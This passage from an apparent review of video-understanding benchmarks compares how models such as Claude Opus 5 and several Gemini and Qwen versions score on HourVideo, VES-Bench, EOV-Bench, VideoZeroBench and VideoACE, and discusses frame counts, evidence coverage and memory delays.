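With 128 frames, Claude Opus 5 did about as well on VideoOdyssey as Gemini 3.1 Pro had. With 512, its score rose by 7 points, and the small drop at 600 is within the margin of error. Comparisons of models on these benchmarks therefore have to use the same number of frames. Even with 512, consecutive frames are almost 13 seconds apart.

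Scores for the same model also vary between papers. *VMSA* (2026) lists 60.4% for GPT-5 on LVBench, while *Molmo2* lists 65.2%.

### Other ways to require more than one moment

Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues (2024) approached the problem through their choice of tasks in *HourVideo*, the benchmark in the last row. They argued that a question about a short segment of a long video tests only search and short-clip understanding. They wrote templates for 18 kinds of question, such as which of two saws someone used more often, or how to get from a building's entrance to the apartment. GPT-4 filled in most of the templates from written narrations of 500 first-person videos lasting 20 to 120 minutes, and people corrected the results. The benchmark has 12,976 questions, but the templates don't guarantee how much of the video each question requires.

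Experts scored 85.0% on a sample of 213 questions, compared with 37.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The set-ups differ a lot, so Claude Opus 5's near-chance score two years later doesn't necessarily mean that models got worse. Gemini received a frame every two seconds, or about 1,370 for an average video, and it answered related questions in batches, so one question could reveal information about another. Guessing is also harder because Chandrasegaran and colleagues removed every question that either of two GPT-4 versions answered correctly without the video, so the most plausible-sounding option is often wrong in the questions that remain.

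In *TRACE*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) built VES-Bench from 600 questions about ordering and counting events, with an average of 3.4 evidence passages per question. To check that each passage was needed, they removed one at a time and had a person and a model try to answer from the rest. They kept a question only if no incomplete set settled the answer. Unlike VideoOdyssey's labels, this test rules out questions that have a long evidence span but can be answered from a single moment.

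The benchmark also records which frames a system looked at. The team's own search system answered 63.5% of the questions correctly, but only 50.7% both correctly and with at least two frames from every evidence passage, so about a fifth of its correct answers lacked that coverage. For counting questions, though, the evidence includes only the times when the event happens, so a system can pass the check without looking at the rest of the video to rule out other occurrences. Ruling out other occurrences was the purpose of VideoOdyssey's surveillance example. The benchmark's videos are also much shorter than VideoOdyssey's, averaging 7.2 minutes.

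*EOV-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well systems retain the same evidence over different lengths of time. As the video plays continuously, systems answer the same 1,217 questions 30 seconds to 8 minutes after the evidence appears, with a separate run for each delay. Smaller sets of questions extend the delay to 32 minutes. Systems with similar average scores differed a lot in how well they retained information as the delay grew. Because the questions and evidence don't change, this is a more direct test of memory than comparing VideoOdyssey's levels.

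### Brief evidence can be just as hard

*VideoZeroBench* (Meng, Tan et al., 2026) labels each of its 500 human-written questions by the least video needed to answer it. A single frame is enough for 216 questions, another 155 need less than 15 seconds of continuous video, and the other 129 need a longer stretch or several moments far apart. The videos average 11 minutes, and the answers are numbers or short phrases, which are hard to guess.

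The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered only 124 questions correctly (24.8%). Even if all 124 were among the 371 questions that need less than 15 seconds, it would have answered only a third of those correctly. Telling the model when the evidence occurs raised its overall score to 33.0%, and also telling it where to look in the picture raised the score to 40.0%. People without these hints scored 67.6% on a sample of 50 questions. Finding the evidence is part of the difficulty, but the model still missed most questions with both hints.

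Fast actions can be hard for models even in clips of less than a minute. *VideoACE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 four-option questions about silent clips of sports, fights and dancing. The evidence for an answer lasts a median of 0.90 seconds. For one question, a model has to tell whether a rod in someone's right hand moves up before or after a rod in the left hand moves down. Both movements happen within half a second, so a model that receives one frame per second gets at most one frame of them.

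The models first answered from one frame per second. They then had tools to request up to 24 frames per second, enlarge part of the picture and revise their answers:

| Model | One frame per second | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 80.8 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75.4 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 65.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 63.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 56.3 | 59.3 |

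(Gemini 4 Argon also wrote the questions, which may have helped it.)

Although these clips last less than a minute, counting was the hardest task without tools, as it was on VideoOdyssey's visual set. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 36.9% of the counting questions correctly when given one frame per second, and 75.0% with tools. The clips were the same length in both cases, but close-ups and repeated attempts may account for some of the gain.
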